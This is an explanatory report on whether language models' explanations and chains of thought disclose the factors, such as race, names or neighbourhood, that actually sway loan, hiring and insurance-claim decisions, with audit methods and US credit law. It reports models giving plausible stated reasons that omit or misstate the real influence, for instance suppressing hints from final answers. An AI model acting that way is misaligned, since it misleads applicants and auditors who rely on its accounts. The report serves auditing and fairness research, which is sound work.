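The true link may be stronger than this, because Rajwal and colleagues counted every wrong answer as biased. If a model misread a question, its answer would be counted as biased even though its reasoning was not, which lowers the correlation. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026), a study of gender bias, supports the general conclusion without relying on a model as judge. Three of its authors annotated 257 chains of thought by hand and found that openly biased statements were only one of several behaviours that accompanied biased answers.

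Rajwal and colleagues also had models answer after reading reasoning that they had written themselves. Unbiased reasoning generally made the answers less biased, and biased reasoning made them more biased, so the text affected the answer, as it had in the frozen-reasoning test.

### Measurements from 2026

Young tested 12 open-weight reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without hints and then with hints pointing to a wrong answer, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured it. In 10,276 cases, the hint caused the model to switch to the suggested wrong answer. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Model size was a poor predictor of how often a model acknowledged the hint.

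Where the acknowledgement appeared matters more for a denial letter. In a rougher count based on keywords, hints came up in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned them in 93 per cent of its chains of thought and in none of its answers. Young suggests that models suppress the information, but the prompt asked them to pick one option, so many answers may have omitted the hint because they were short. In either case, a company that keeps only the final answer will lose most of the evidence, so an insurer that uses a reasoning model should store the chain of thought with the claim.

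A model's chain of thought is less likely to reveal a factor that influenced its answer when the model has to infer that factor from raw material. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K2.6. They gave each model clues to the user's leanings, such as political conservatism, and asked for its view on an issue such as resettling refugees. When an answer followed the user's leanings, they checked whether the model had stated in its reasoning that it was tailoring the answer. All 15 models stated this less often when they had to infer the leanings from emails or browsing history than when they read a plain summary. They also stated it less often when the clue came from a software tool than when it came from the user's message. The gap between these two sources ranged from 8 to 77 percentage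 points, and telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably close it.

A low rate of disclosure matters only if models act on the clue, so Gema and colleagues also multiplied the rate at which models follow the clue by the rate at which they don't disclose it. If half of all answers follow the user's leanings and models disclose this in their reasoning for 30 per cent of those, then 35 per cent of all answers follow the leanings without disclosure. The study covered political and similar leanings, not bias against a group. But a language model handling the roof claim would probably get the area's history in the harder form, as rows of past claims returned by a database.

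It is harder for a model to leave a factor out of its reasoning when using that factor requires a calculation. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) repeated an earlier experiment on this with eleven models and got the same result. When a model had to do a calculation to get the answer from a hint, its reasoning tended to reveal this. Approving Canadians or marking down a postcode requires no calculation, so the biases that matter most in lending and insurance are among the easiest to leave unstated.

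Less is known about the most capable models, because their developers control most of the evidence. In *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, Davies and Bearman (2026) reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had published by October 2026 and found that none of them reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic's tests consistently find some unfaithful reasoning, though less in its more powerful models. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was less faithful than an earlier model's in some scenarios. Astra is also substantially better at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, which could make it easier to leave a factor out, though this doesn't prove that it does. Google DeepMind's safety reports do not cover faithfulness systematically.

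### Would a model state a respectable proxy more readily than race?

A language model that reads a whole claim file might see both the area's claims history and the owner's name, which can suggest her race. If it relied on both, it might be more likely to mention the claims history, because that sounds like a proper factor for an insurer to consider. This is an inference, since none of these experiments compared the two directly.

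In the loan experiment, the model readily cited net income but never cited nationality. Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi (2025), in *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, suggest a general explanation. On questions about images, they found that reasoning models often acknowledged following a written hint but hardly ever acknowledged favouring an object because it was on the left. They hypothesise that models mention an influence when it seems reasonable to rely on it. If so, a model would be more likely to mention relying on claims history than on race, because relying on race would not seem reasonable.

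Young's results are harder to reconcile with this idea. The table shows how often, according to two methods, the reasoning acknowledged each type of hint when the hint had changed the answer. One method used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge whether the reasoning relied on the hint. The other searched for keywords and sent only the unclear cases to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Keywords and panel |
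|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Hidden data lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The grading system expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Unauthorised access revealed this answer | 79.4% | 88.4% |

By Claude's count, models most often acknowledged the least respectable source, an answer key that someone had accessed without permission. But that hint also included an instruction to use the information, which may have made it easier to mention. The ranking depends on the counting method too, since the professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by Claude's count and the highest by keyword search, probably because the search counted any mention of a professor.

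*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* provides stronger evidence against the inference. The study looked for explanations so misleading that all five predictor models mispredicted another model's behaviour. When the task was to guess people's incomes, changing a person's education made such failures at least 40 per cent more likely, and changing their occupation also raised the rate. Changing their sex, race or age made no difference. The researchers concluded that models mostly struggle to describe how they use the most relevant factors, and that hiding social bias is not the main problem.

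The inference therefore seems plausible for a chat model trained to avoid discriminatory language, but the evidence is mixed. If it is right, an insurer could easily find its area-based denials by searching the letters for words such as "area" or "neighbourhood". That search would miss a denial that depended on the owner's name, because the letter would probably give another reason, such as wear.

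### How much self-explanations reveal

Models' explanations are still informative on average, since they help to predict what a model will do in similar cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* measured this for 18 models on 7,000 pairs of cases from areas such as health and business. The score was the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations delivered:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

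For example, if an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has added 10 of a possible 30 points, which gives a score of one third. All 18 models had positive scores, between 11 and 37 per cent, though accuracy rose by only 4 to 11 percentage points. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar test in which people as well as models made the predictions, and *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* describes those results as positive too.

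The researchers then replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The score fell by 2 to 4 points, so a model's own explanations do seem to contain some information about its decisions that another model's lack. But most of the benefit remained. For Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, the score was 30.2 per cent with their own explanations and 28.0 per cent with another model's. Much of the benefit apparently comes from sensible reasoning about the case, which any capable model could supply. Such reasoning would not help a reviewer find an arbitrary bias.

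About 5 to 15 per cent of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model. In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose to continue, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, so this neutral-sounding principle could not have been the whole reason. Feature attributions can also mislead, so a reviewer can't solve the problem just by switching to another kind of explanation.

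### Training models to report what influenced them

Rewarding outcomes does not reliably produce disclosure, so several groups have tried to train models directly to disclose the factors they use. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) first taught GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini the preferences of 100 imaginary customers, including Macbeth choosing a flat and others choosing between loans or holidays. The researchers gave each customer random weights for five features, such as ceiling height, and showed the models 50 of that customer's choices but never the weights.

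Plunkett and colleagues asked the trained models in a separate conversation how heavily they weighed each feature. The answers had a correlation of about 0.5 with the weights the models actually used. The original models' answers had almost no correlation with those weights, so the trained models were not just guessing from common sense. The researchers then trained the models further on correct reports for half of the customers and tested them on the other half, where the correlation rose to about 0.75. This training also made the models better at reporting preferences that nobody had deliberately taught them.

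This result is more encouraging than the loan experiment, but Plunkett and colleagues asked for the weights directly, whereas the loan model only had to justify each decision. An insurer could likewise ask its model how much an area's claims history counts in general and compare the answer with reruns. However, features such as ceiling height are harmless, and a model might report its use of race less accurately. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which also trains models to report behaviours they have learned, notes that their self-awareness is unreliable without such training.

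Turning a standard model into a reasoning model does not seem to be enough to make it state the factors it uses. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) cites a study in which reasoning models acknowledged artificial hints in 59 per cent of cases, against 7 per cent for other models, but found no such advantage for realistic biases such as race.

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) trained a model to state when a hint had influenced its answer. They asked the model a question with a hint in it, such as a professor's opinion, and asked it again without the hint. A second model read the reasoning the first model gave with the hint and tried to predict its answer without the hint. If the hint had changed the answer and the reasoning did not mention this, the prediction would usually be wrong. The first model then rewrote its reasoning to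 state the hint's influence, and training favoured the new version over the old one. The method also discouraged the model from saying that a hint had influenced its answer when it had not.

Hase and Potts tried this on models with up to 235 billion parameters. The method raised the second model's score at detecting the influence of hints by about 35 points, on a measure that combines catching real influences with avoiding false alarms. Accuracy on more general questions about how the model would answer related cases improved by only 2 points.

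The training teaches a model to state its influences but does not teach it to resist them. A claims model trained this way might cite the area's history in every denial and still deny just as many claims. The improvement also did not extend to hints against an answer rather than for one. A bad claims history is a reason against paying, so an insurer would have to test separately whether its model disclosed that kind of influence.

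## Testing for factors the stated reasons omit

A company can test for unstated factors by changing one detail in a file and checking whether the decision changes. The loan model that favoured Canadians would have failed this test, but only if somebody had thought to change the applicant's nationality. A claim file contains hundreds of details that might sway a model, from the owner's spelling to the name of her contractor. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues use language models to do most of the work of guessing which details matter.

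### An automated search

They count a factor as unstated if it meets two conditions. Changing the factor must shift decisions in one direction significantly more often than in the other, according to McNemar's test. The model must also cite the factor as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the cases where the decision flipped. The first condition excludes details that the model ignores and those that flip decisions about equally often in both directions. The second excludes anything the model openly relies on, even if relying on it is unfair.

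In the earlier matched-pair example, changing the area flipped 140 of 1,000 decisions, and the flips leaned significantly against the minority area. The area would count as an unstated factor if the model cited it in no more than 42 of those 140 claims.

The search starts with 30 representative applications. A language model reads them without seeing the decisions and proposes factors that might influence a biased person. For each factor, the model suggests one edit that adds or strengthens it and one that removes or reverses it, such as changing "He/him" to "She/her" on a résumé. A second model makes both edits to each application. A third checks a sample of the resulting pairs for other changes that could affect the decision.

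This check eliminated 42 per cent of the proposed factors. Résumé length failed the check because shortening the résumés also removed accomplishments. School prestige failed because some edits replaced a Harvard bachelor's degree with a two-year degree from a community college.

The model under test then decides on unedited applications. If more than 30 per cent of its responses cite a factor, the search drops that factor as openly stated. It tests the others on edited pairs, starting with 200 applications and adding more in stages. At each stage, another model reads the reasoning behind the flipped decisions and drops any factor cited too often. The search stops testing a factor early when the evidence is overwhelming or when the factor has almost no chance of becoming significant, which saves about a third of the queries. With so many factors, some would look significant by chance, so the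 researchers divide the usual 5 per cent significance level by the number of factors they test. For 100 factors, the threshold for each is 0.05 per cent.

### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on 1,336 hiring cases, 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications. Every model had at least one unstated factor. The table shows how many models had each kind.

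| Task | Gender | Race or ethnicity | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | 5 | 5 | Knowledge of Spanish (1) |
| Loans | 5 | 2 | Good English (3), formal tone (2), religion (1) |
| Admissions | 3 | 4 | None |

The effects were small, between 1.5 and 6 percentage points. Every gender effect favoured women and every race effect favoured the minority group, the reverse of redlining. The model still treated people differently because of a protected characteristic, and the losing applicant could not have learned this from the model's reasoning.

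Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved loan applicants 3.7 percentage points more often when their applications gave a minority religion instead of a majority one. Its explanations cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where this change altered the decision. The gap in favour of applicants from ethnic minorities was larger, at 6 points. In one pair of applications, a 55-year-old janitor with an income of $156,564 wanted a loan to buy a motorcycle. The model rejected him when the application described him as Caucasian, explaining that the income was implausible for a janitor and might indicate fraud. It approved him when the application described him as African American, citing "a strong income level". The rejection on its own would look like careful fraud screening. An insurance claims model could similarly flag a repair estimate as suspicious for some claimants but not for others.

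Someone listing factors to test by hand would probably have left out the quality of the applicant's English. Approval rates for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and two versions of its Gemma 3 were 2.1 to 4.8 percentage points higher when the English was flawless than when it was full of mistakes. In one case, the model's explanation for a rejection cited a low credit score, although the score was the same in both versions of the application. Mistakes in English can indicate that someone grew up abroad, so they could be a proxy for national origin. This could matter in home insurance claims, where owners may describe the damage in their own words.

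About a third of the reported effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that include zero, which seems to contradict the significance tests. The intervals are too wide because the researchers used a formula that ignores the pairing of the applications. Repeated runs are a better guide to reliability. In five runs on loans with the smaller Gemma model, the search found a gender effect every time, effects of English and tone four times, and an ethnicity effect only twice. It never found opposite biases in different runs.

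Some of the factors with the largest effects appeared in the models' stated reasons. In one hiring test, moving a candidate's address from a distant country to the employer's city raised the acceptance rate by 20 points, and the stated reasons included location in every flipped case. A candidate's stated willingness to learn raised it by 18 points, and the reasons always included that too. An auditor who looked only for unstated factors would therefore miss some of the factors that change the most decisions.

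### Models that disclose more

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast wrote about demographics much more often than the other models. In university admissions, it brought up race in 67.5 per cent of its responses to unedited applications, compared with 6 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 1 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4. It guessed applicants' backgrounds from their names and schools, and sometimes counted them in the applicant's favour because they would add diversity. When deciding on loans, it sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant.

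The search found 30 unstated factors in the other six models, and only three of them were also unstated factors for Grok. It excluded 10 of the other 27 because Grok mentioned them and 17 because their effect on Grok was not significant. This does not prove that Grok is less biased. In admissions, Grok mentioned one of the race factors so often that the search dropped it before running any edited pairs and never measured its effect on Grok's decisions.

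The definition also counts a factor as cited when the model dismisses it. A claims model could write that the neighbourhood played no part in its decision, reject the claim because of the neighbourhood, and still pass as transparent. An auditor should count statements that dismiss a factor separately and compare them with the flips.

Arcuschin and colleagues concluded that reasoning models are no more open about realistic biases from a comparison of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary chat model built from the same base. In loan decisions, the reasoning model cited 97.0 per cent of the factors that significantly affected its decisions, and the chat model cited 97.2 per cent. Each model had three unstated factors, but not the same three, since only the reasoning model favoured women and only the chat model favoured a formal tone.

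All seven models are now old, but newer ones also omit influences from their stated reasons. In a task from *Value Leakage* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose activities at random. Its choices leaned towards the activities it preferred, and its full chain of thought never mentioned this. The bias came from the model's own values, not from demographics.

### How far to trust the search

To test whether the search could find known biases, the researchers planted some in the larger Gemma model. They told the model to favour or penalise a factor, and either to hide this or to disclose it. The search found 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction of all 34 right. It correctly excluded all 40 biases the model was told to disclose.

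Real biases are harder to find than the planted ones. The researchers took the planted factors from the search's own proposals, so the test could not show how often the search fails to propose a factor. They also told the model to always approve or always reject on the basis of the factor, whereas the real effects were a few points. With 1,000 to 2,000 pairs and such a strict significance level, an effect must be at least about 4 or 5 points for the search to have an 80 per cent chance of finding it. A clean result therefore gives an insurer evidence against large hidden biases in the factors tested, but little evidence about smaller biases or other factors.

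The edits are another weak point, because a pair may differ in some way that the quality-checking model missed. A human annotator rated 75 pairs on the same five-point scale and came within one point of the model's rating in only 80 per cent of cases.

The model that judges whether a factor was cited also makes mistakes. It agreed with human annotators on 84 of 100 responses. It tends to confuse mentioning a factor with relying on it, which explains all six hidden biases that the search missed. In a claims file, the address appears in nearly every summary, so this confusion could lead the model to mark the area as openly stated in letters that never gave it as a reason.

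The search also cannot show whether a factor is improper. For example, it might reveal that a model pays more claims when the photographs are sharp, which could be reasonable.

### Looking inside the model

Someone who has a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, can also study its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it reads a file. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) used activations to detect and remove the influence of race on models' hiring decisions.

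The researchers first gave the models a short prompt with an instruction not to discriminate, and the models treated Black and white candidates almost equally. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name and a description of its culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent. Interview rates now differed by up to 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and female candidates. The gaps persisted when the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from the description of Meta's culture. An insurer that tests its claims model with a simplified prompt could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

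A keyword search and a review by another model both found no mention of race or gender in the reasoning. The researchers also examined 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the candidate's demographics, and found no acknowledgment of this influence in the model's reasoning for any of them.

To remove the influence of race, they first had to find it. They ran a model on invented scenarios that signalled either a Black or a white person, averaged the activations for each group and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a direction, u, along which the model's activations differ by race. For any activation v, the correction is

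v′ = v − (v·u − b)u,

where v·u is how far the activation lies along that direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. Suppose files about Black people average 4 on this scale and files about white people average 2, so the midpoint is 3. A file at 4.2 moves down to 3 and a file at 1.9 moves up to 3. The rest of the activation stays the same. The researchers did this for race and gender at every layer.

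The correction reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every case, and usually to below 1. On a general knowledge test, two of the four models lost less than half a point, and the other two lost 1.1 and 3.7 points.

In a further experiment, the researchers tested a possible proxy for race by adding membership of a college alumni network to résumés without names. The colleges were Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, and Georgetown and Emory, which are mostly white. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. Removing the race direction, which the researchers had found using names, greatly reduced this preference, so the models were probably treating the college as a sign of race rather than reacting to its prestige. Removing the direction is the internal equivalent of adding race to an insurer's data to see whether the area's claims history loses its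 predictive power.

#### University names in mortgage lending

In *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, Cook and Kazinnik (2025) ran a similar test on five open models from the summer of 2024. They asked the models to set interest rates for 197 simulated mortgage applicants. Each applicant appeared once as a graduate of Brigham Young University, where fewer than 1 per cent of students are Black, and once as a graduate of Howard.

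All five models charged the Howard graduates more on average, even when given each applicant's full financial profile. The gaps ranged from 1 to 16 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point). Three of the gaps exceeded the 6.5 basis points that an earlier study found among human lenders after similar controls. When the prompt named the applicant's race instead, the gaps ranged from 5 to 32 basis points.

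The researchers traced race inside the models by writing pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "Black" or "white" and extracting the main direction in which the activations differed. They then measured how closely each word in a new sentence aligned with that direction. In the example they show, the university's name aligned strongly and the other words hardly at all. This supports the idea that the model treated the university as a racial cue, but the comparison isolates race less well than the one in hiring. Nearly all students at Brigham Young belong to the Latter-day Saints church, so changing the university also changed the applicant's likely religion.

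Adding or subtracting some of the race direction reduced the gaps by about a third on average and about 70 per cent at best. Cook and Kazinnik chose the correction strength that worked best on the same applications they used to measure the reduction, so it may be smaller on new applications. They also applied the correction only to Black applicants or only to white applicants. A lender who did the same would have to know each applicant's race and run the model differently depending on it. Karvonen and Marks's correction avoids this problem because it moves everyone to the same midpoint.

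#### Race that the model stores but does not seem to use

A model can carry a strong internal signal of race and still treat people equally. Tripathy and Buckmann (2026), in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, gave Google's Gemma 3 12B 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in the applicant's name. The model approved 27.3 per cent of those with white-associated names and 27.1 per cent of those with Black-associated names, and the decision flipped in 22 pairs. The difference between the two groups' activations grew from layer to layer until the last, where it almost vanished.

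The researchers then added the difference to the middle layers at up to 40 times its normal size. This led the model to deny nearly all of the white applicants it had previously approved in a small sample. Pushing the activations of rejected Black applicants in the opposite direction rarely produced an approval. Differences between names from the same racial group had much less effect.

The difference was normally only about 1 per cent as large as the activations, so multiplying it by 40 made it a very large disturbance. The experiment shows that this model could discriminate if something amplified the signal, but not that it discriminated without amplification. *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (2026) likewise finds that models can internally represent some groups of people as more competent than others, even when tests of their behaviour detect no difference.

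Auditors should treat an internal signal of race as a reason to run more tests. Any model trained on a wide range of text will associate Howard University with Black students, and *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026) concludes that bias comes from how a model uses such associations, not from their presence. Finding no internal signal of race would not rule out bias either. Tripathy and Buckmann also tried sparse autoencoders, a common tool for splitting activations into separate concepts, and found no feature for race, although race was clearly affecting the activations.

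### How alignment training changes hiring preferences

Cook and Kazinnik mostly found bias against Black applicants, but the automated search and Karvonen and Marks found preferences for women and minority applicants. One source of such preferences is alignment training, further training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) measured its effect in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, using 29 models and 177 occupations. Each model chose between two candidates 70,800 times. The résumés stated gender, race and disability, and a regression separated their influence from that of qualifications.

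On average, the trained assistants would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man about 53 times in 100, a Black candidate over a white one about 52 times, and a disabled candidate over a non-disabled one only about 48 times. Human employers showed a different pattern in past field experiments: they gave Black applicants 32 per cent fewer positive responses than equally qualified white applicants, and disabled applicants 41 per cent fewer than others.

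For ten of the assistants, the researchers also had the version from before alignment training. Training increased the advantage of women and Black candidates roughly fivefold and made the penalty for disability about two and a half times as large. But the earlier versions hardly responded to qualifications either, and training increased the weight on qualifications three- to fivefold, so part of the change is that the trained models responded more to the résumé overall.

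In one model, Olmo-3-32B, the researchers changed a single demographic label and measured how far the activations moved towards choosing that candidate. By the last layer, alignment training had shifted the effect of being a woman or Black in the candidate's favour, and the effect of disability slightly against the candidate. The researchers suggest the difference arises because training examples that argue for equal treatment mention disability less often than gender or race, but they have not tested this by changing the data.

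For an insurer, this means a bias can appear or change direction when a supplier retrains the model, even if the insurer's own claims data stays the same. It also means a test for race alone could miss a penalty for another group.

### Who can run these tests

Anyone who can submit files and read the responses can run the automated search. An insurer can run it on a model it rents from another company, and a regulator could run it with access to the insurer's system. Testing one factor on 1,000 claims takes 2,000 decisions, or 4,000 if the auditor runs each version twice to measure random variation. The homeowner cannot run the search because she has only one claim and one letter.

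Measuring a model's internal representation of race requires access to its weights, and removing that representation also requires control over the model while it runs. Insurers that host an open model can do both, but those that rent a closed model have to ask the developer. Comparing a model before and after alignment training requires both versions, which developers of closed models rarely release.

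### An audit of the roof claim

Suppose the insurer's model is a language model that reads the whole claim file, including the owner's name and her account of the storm. The insurer audits it on 1,000 past claims. It asks another model to propose factors and adds suggestions from adjusters and a local fair-housing group, who know things about the neighbourhoods that a language model may not. For each factor it prepares two versions of every claim, and a person checks a sample of the edits. The results might look like this:

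| Change to the file | Denied only in the first version | Denied only in the second | McNemar's statistic | Flips where the model cited the factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area A's claims history, or area B's | 90 | 50 | 11.4 | 118 of 140 |
| A name common among minority owners, or white owners | 40 | 16 | 10.3 | 3 of 56 |
| Account with spelling mistakes, or without | 36 | 14 | 9.7 | 2 of 50 |
| Blurry photographs, or sharp ones | 70 | 10 | 45.0 | 72 of 80 |
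| Dark roof, or light roof | 12 | 11 | 0.04 | 0 of 23 |

Because five factors are tested, each has to reach the 1 per cent level, which means a statistic above about 6.6. All of them do except the colour of the roof.

The owner's name and her spelling are unstated factors. The name has no legitimate bearing on a damaged roof, so the insurer should remove it from the files before the model reads them and run the test again. It should also check the denial letters for the 40 claims that the model denied only when the file had a minority owner's name. If most of those letters cite "gradual wear", the insurer should start by reopening past claims from minority owners that were denied on that ground.

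The area is different because the model cites it in 84 per cent of the flipped claims. An automated search would drop it as openly stated, but the auditor still has to find out whether it is a proxy for race. One way is to keep the claims history the same and change only the address, choosing areas with similar weather and housing but different racial makeup. If decisions change, the model is using something it has learned about the place itself. *Is Your Neighborhood Safe?* (2026) uses a similar design, comparing language models' safety ratings for neighbourhoods in Chicago and Los Angeles with recorded violent crime and census demographics to show how closely the ratings follow each.

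If the decisions depend only on the history figures, the insurer still needs random inspections in both areas to learn whether those figures reflect a real hazard or years of heavier scrutiny.

An insurer with access to the weights can also remove the race direction and repeat the test on the area. If the split then falls from 90 and 50 to 62 and 58, the area probably affected decisions mostly through race. If it stays close to 90 and 50, the cause could be a real hazard or adjusters who scrutinised area A more heavily regardless of the owner's race. The insurer should also remove an unrelated direction as a comparison, because any disturbance may change some decisions, and check that the model still responds properly to local hail records. *Tracing the Latent Threads* found that models link racial cues to geographic associations, so removing one could damage the other.

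The insurer should repeat the audit whenever its supplier updates the model or its staff rewrite the prompt, because Karvonen and Marks found that adding a paragraph about company culture brought back a bias that an earlier test had missed.

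## What the law requires denial reasons to say

How much a company must tell the homeowner in a denial letter depends on where she lives and what it denied her. American credit law has unusually detailed rules on denial reasons. These rules don't cover insurance claims, but they show how much a duty to explain can achieve when a model's explanations are poor.

### Reasons for credit denials

Regulation B is the federal regulation that sets out how lenders must comply with the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A lender has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it turns down a consumer, it must give the specific principal reasons or say that the applicant has a right to them. According to the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, it isn't enough to say that the applicant fell short of the lender's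 "internal standards or policies" or failed to reach a qualifying score.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the regulation and publishes an official commentary on it. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender using a credit score may not leave out a principal factor, such as "age of automobile", even if its relevance would be unclear to the applicant. But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted. For example, a lender can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

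A fluent but unfaithful reason therefore breaks the rule. The loan model that learned to reject Americans would have broken it every time it cited financial strain and left out nationality. The commentary also forbids lenders to cite an "incomplete application" when they had enough information to decide. A bare "Other", which some models used more often for minority tracts, is not specific. However, an applicant cannot tell from a plausible letter that the stated reason is false.

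The rule also does little to expose a proxy when the stated reason is faithful. A lender could accurately cite "default rates in your area" without adding that the rates were high because earlier lenders had offered people there worse loans.

The commentary is hard to apply to language models. It requires the reasons for a scoring system's decision to come from the factors scored, and the reasons for a person's decision to come from what that person reviewed. A language model that reads a whole file is neither a person nor a system with a fixed list of scored factors. Its reasons must still be accurate, but the two methods the commentary suggests for selecting reasons both assume a score for each factor. A lender would need something like the reruns described earlier to find out which reasons were accurate.

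#### The withdrawn circulars

In Circular 2022-03, the CFPB said that lenders could not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons for a denial. In Circular 2023-03, it warned them not to choose the closest reason on the regulation's sample form when the real reason was not listed. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both circulars as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. According to America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, the agency called the withdrawals "not necessarily final" but said that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance.

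The circulars interpreted an existing duty, which remains, but lenders no longer have a clear warning that it applies to AI. Under the regulation's appendix, as reproduced by CustomsMobile, "proper use" of the sample forms satisfies the duty to give reasons. Without the 2023 circular, a lender can more easily argue that picking the closest reason on the form is proper use. The commentary's accuracy requirement is still a good answer to that argument.

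### Regulation B without disparate impact

For almost fifty years, Regulation B allowed disparate impact claims, which do not require proof of intent. A rule in force since 21 July 2026 removed them. The official text, the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), now says the Act does not provide for an "effects test".

The rule still prohibits one kind of proxy discrimination, in which lenders use neutral criteria that "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics. For example, a lender may not mark down certain postcodes to avoid Black borrowers. On the CFPB's reading, the lender does not break the law if its model learned to mark down those postcodes in training without anyone intending it.

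The word "applied" might cover a lender that discovers the proxy and keeps using it, which Prince and Schwarcz would treat as intentional. But knowing about a harm does not always mean intending it. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court required proof that the state had acted because of the harm to women, not merely in spite of it. A lender could similarly say that it kept the postcode to predict defaults, in spite of the effect on Black applicants.

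#### The dispute over the Act's wording

The CFPB argues mainly from the credit law's text. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that the Fair Housing Act covers disparate impact, relying heavily on the words "otherwise make unavailable", which describe a result. The credit law only forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. Critics answer that the Fair Housing Act's provision on home loans also lacks wording about results, yet the Court read it to cover disparate impact. The CFPB replies that this provision sits beside an exemption for property appraisers that would be pointless if only intent mattered, and that the credit law has nothing similar.

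Critics also cite a 1976 Senate report saying that courts could look at the effects of a lender's practices. The CFPB does not dispute what the report says but gives the Act's wording more weight. The question is more open than either side suggests. Regulators had long read the Act as the critics do, but by the CFPB's account only two federal appeals courts had found that it allows disparate impact claims, and neither analysed its text.

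#### Arguments about the consequences

Supporters of the rule say disparate impact claims push lenders to consider race to make their results look balanced. The concern has some basis, since the discrimination-free pricing formula needs data on race. The CFPB adds that such claims burden AI developers and could hold back models that would extend credit to more people. One industry group argued that lenders have every incentive to lend to anyone creditworthy. That argument is weaker for a model trained on biased decisions, because the lender may not know it is turning away creditworthy applicants.

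Most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it. Critics argued that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights' *When Machines Discriminate* (2026) makes the same argument, noting that most AI systems are not deliberately designed to discriminate. The CFPB answers that if neutral policies with unequal effects escape liability, Congress chose that result. This addresses the legal objection but not the practical difficulty of proving intent.

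The rule may also discourage lenders from testing their models. Some lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own results. The CFPB declined, saying the necessary guidance would be too detailed for a regulation. A cautious lender might stop checking and miss an unintended proxy.

Other laws still allow disparate impact claims. LexBlog's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026), which welcomes the rule, notes that mortgage lenders still face them under the Fair Housing Act and that states such as New Jersey have their own rules. The change therefore matters most for credit cards, car loans and other borrowing unrelated to housing. *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, from the consumer law group NCLC, adds that borrowers can still ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of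 the Act.

The National Fair Housing Alliance and another non-profit sued in May 2026 to challenge the revised Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) rule. Two companies joined them, one that provides statistical analysis to lenders and others, and one that develops software, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Advocacy Groups and Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule* (2026). The plaintiffs did not ask the court to suspend the rule while the case proceeds, and Consumer Finance Monitor reports that written arguments are scheduled from 29 September into December.

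### Whether a stated reason can prove intent

If liability under the credit law now depends on what people at the company intended, a stated reason for denial is of limited use as evidence, because it describes, at best, what the model did. A letter that cites the applicant's area doesn't explain why the company gave the model that input. An email or a record of the inputs that staff considered and rejected would be better evidence of intent.

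A false denial reason can help an applicant prove discrimination more than a true one would. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), an age discrimination case, the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from proof that the employer's explanation was false. The CFPB also says that neutral policies can be illegal if they are "proxies or pretexts" for discrimination. Suppose a lender's letter cites collateral, but rerunning the model shows that the neighbourhood affected the decision and the collateral didn't. The applicant could argue that the lender gave a false reason to hide the real one.

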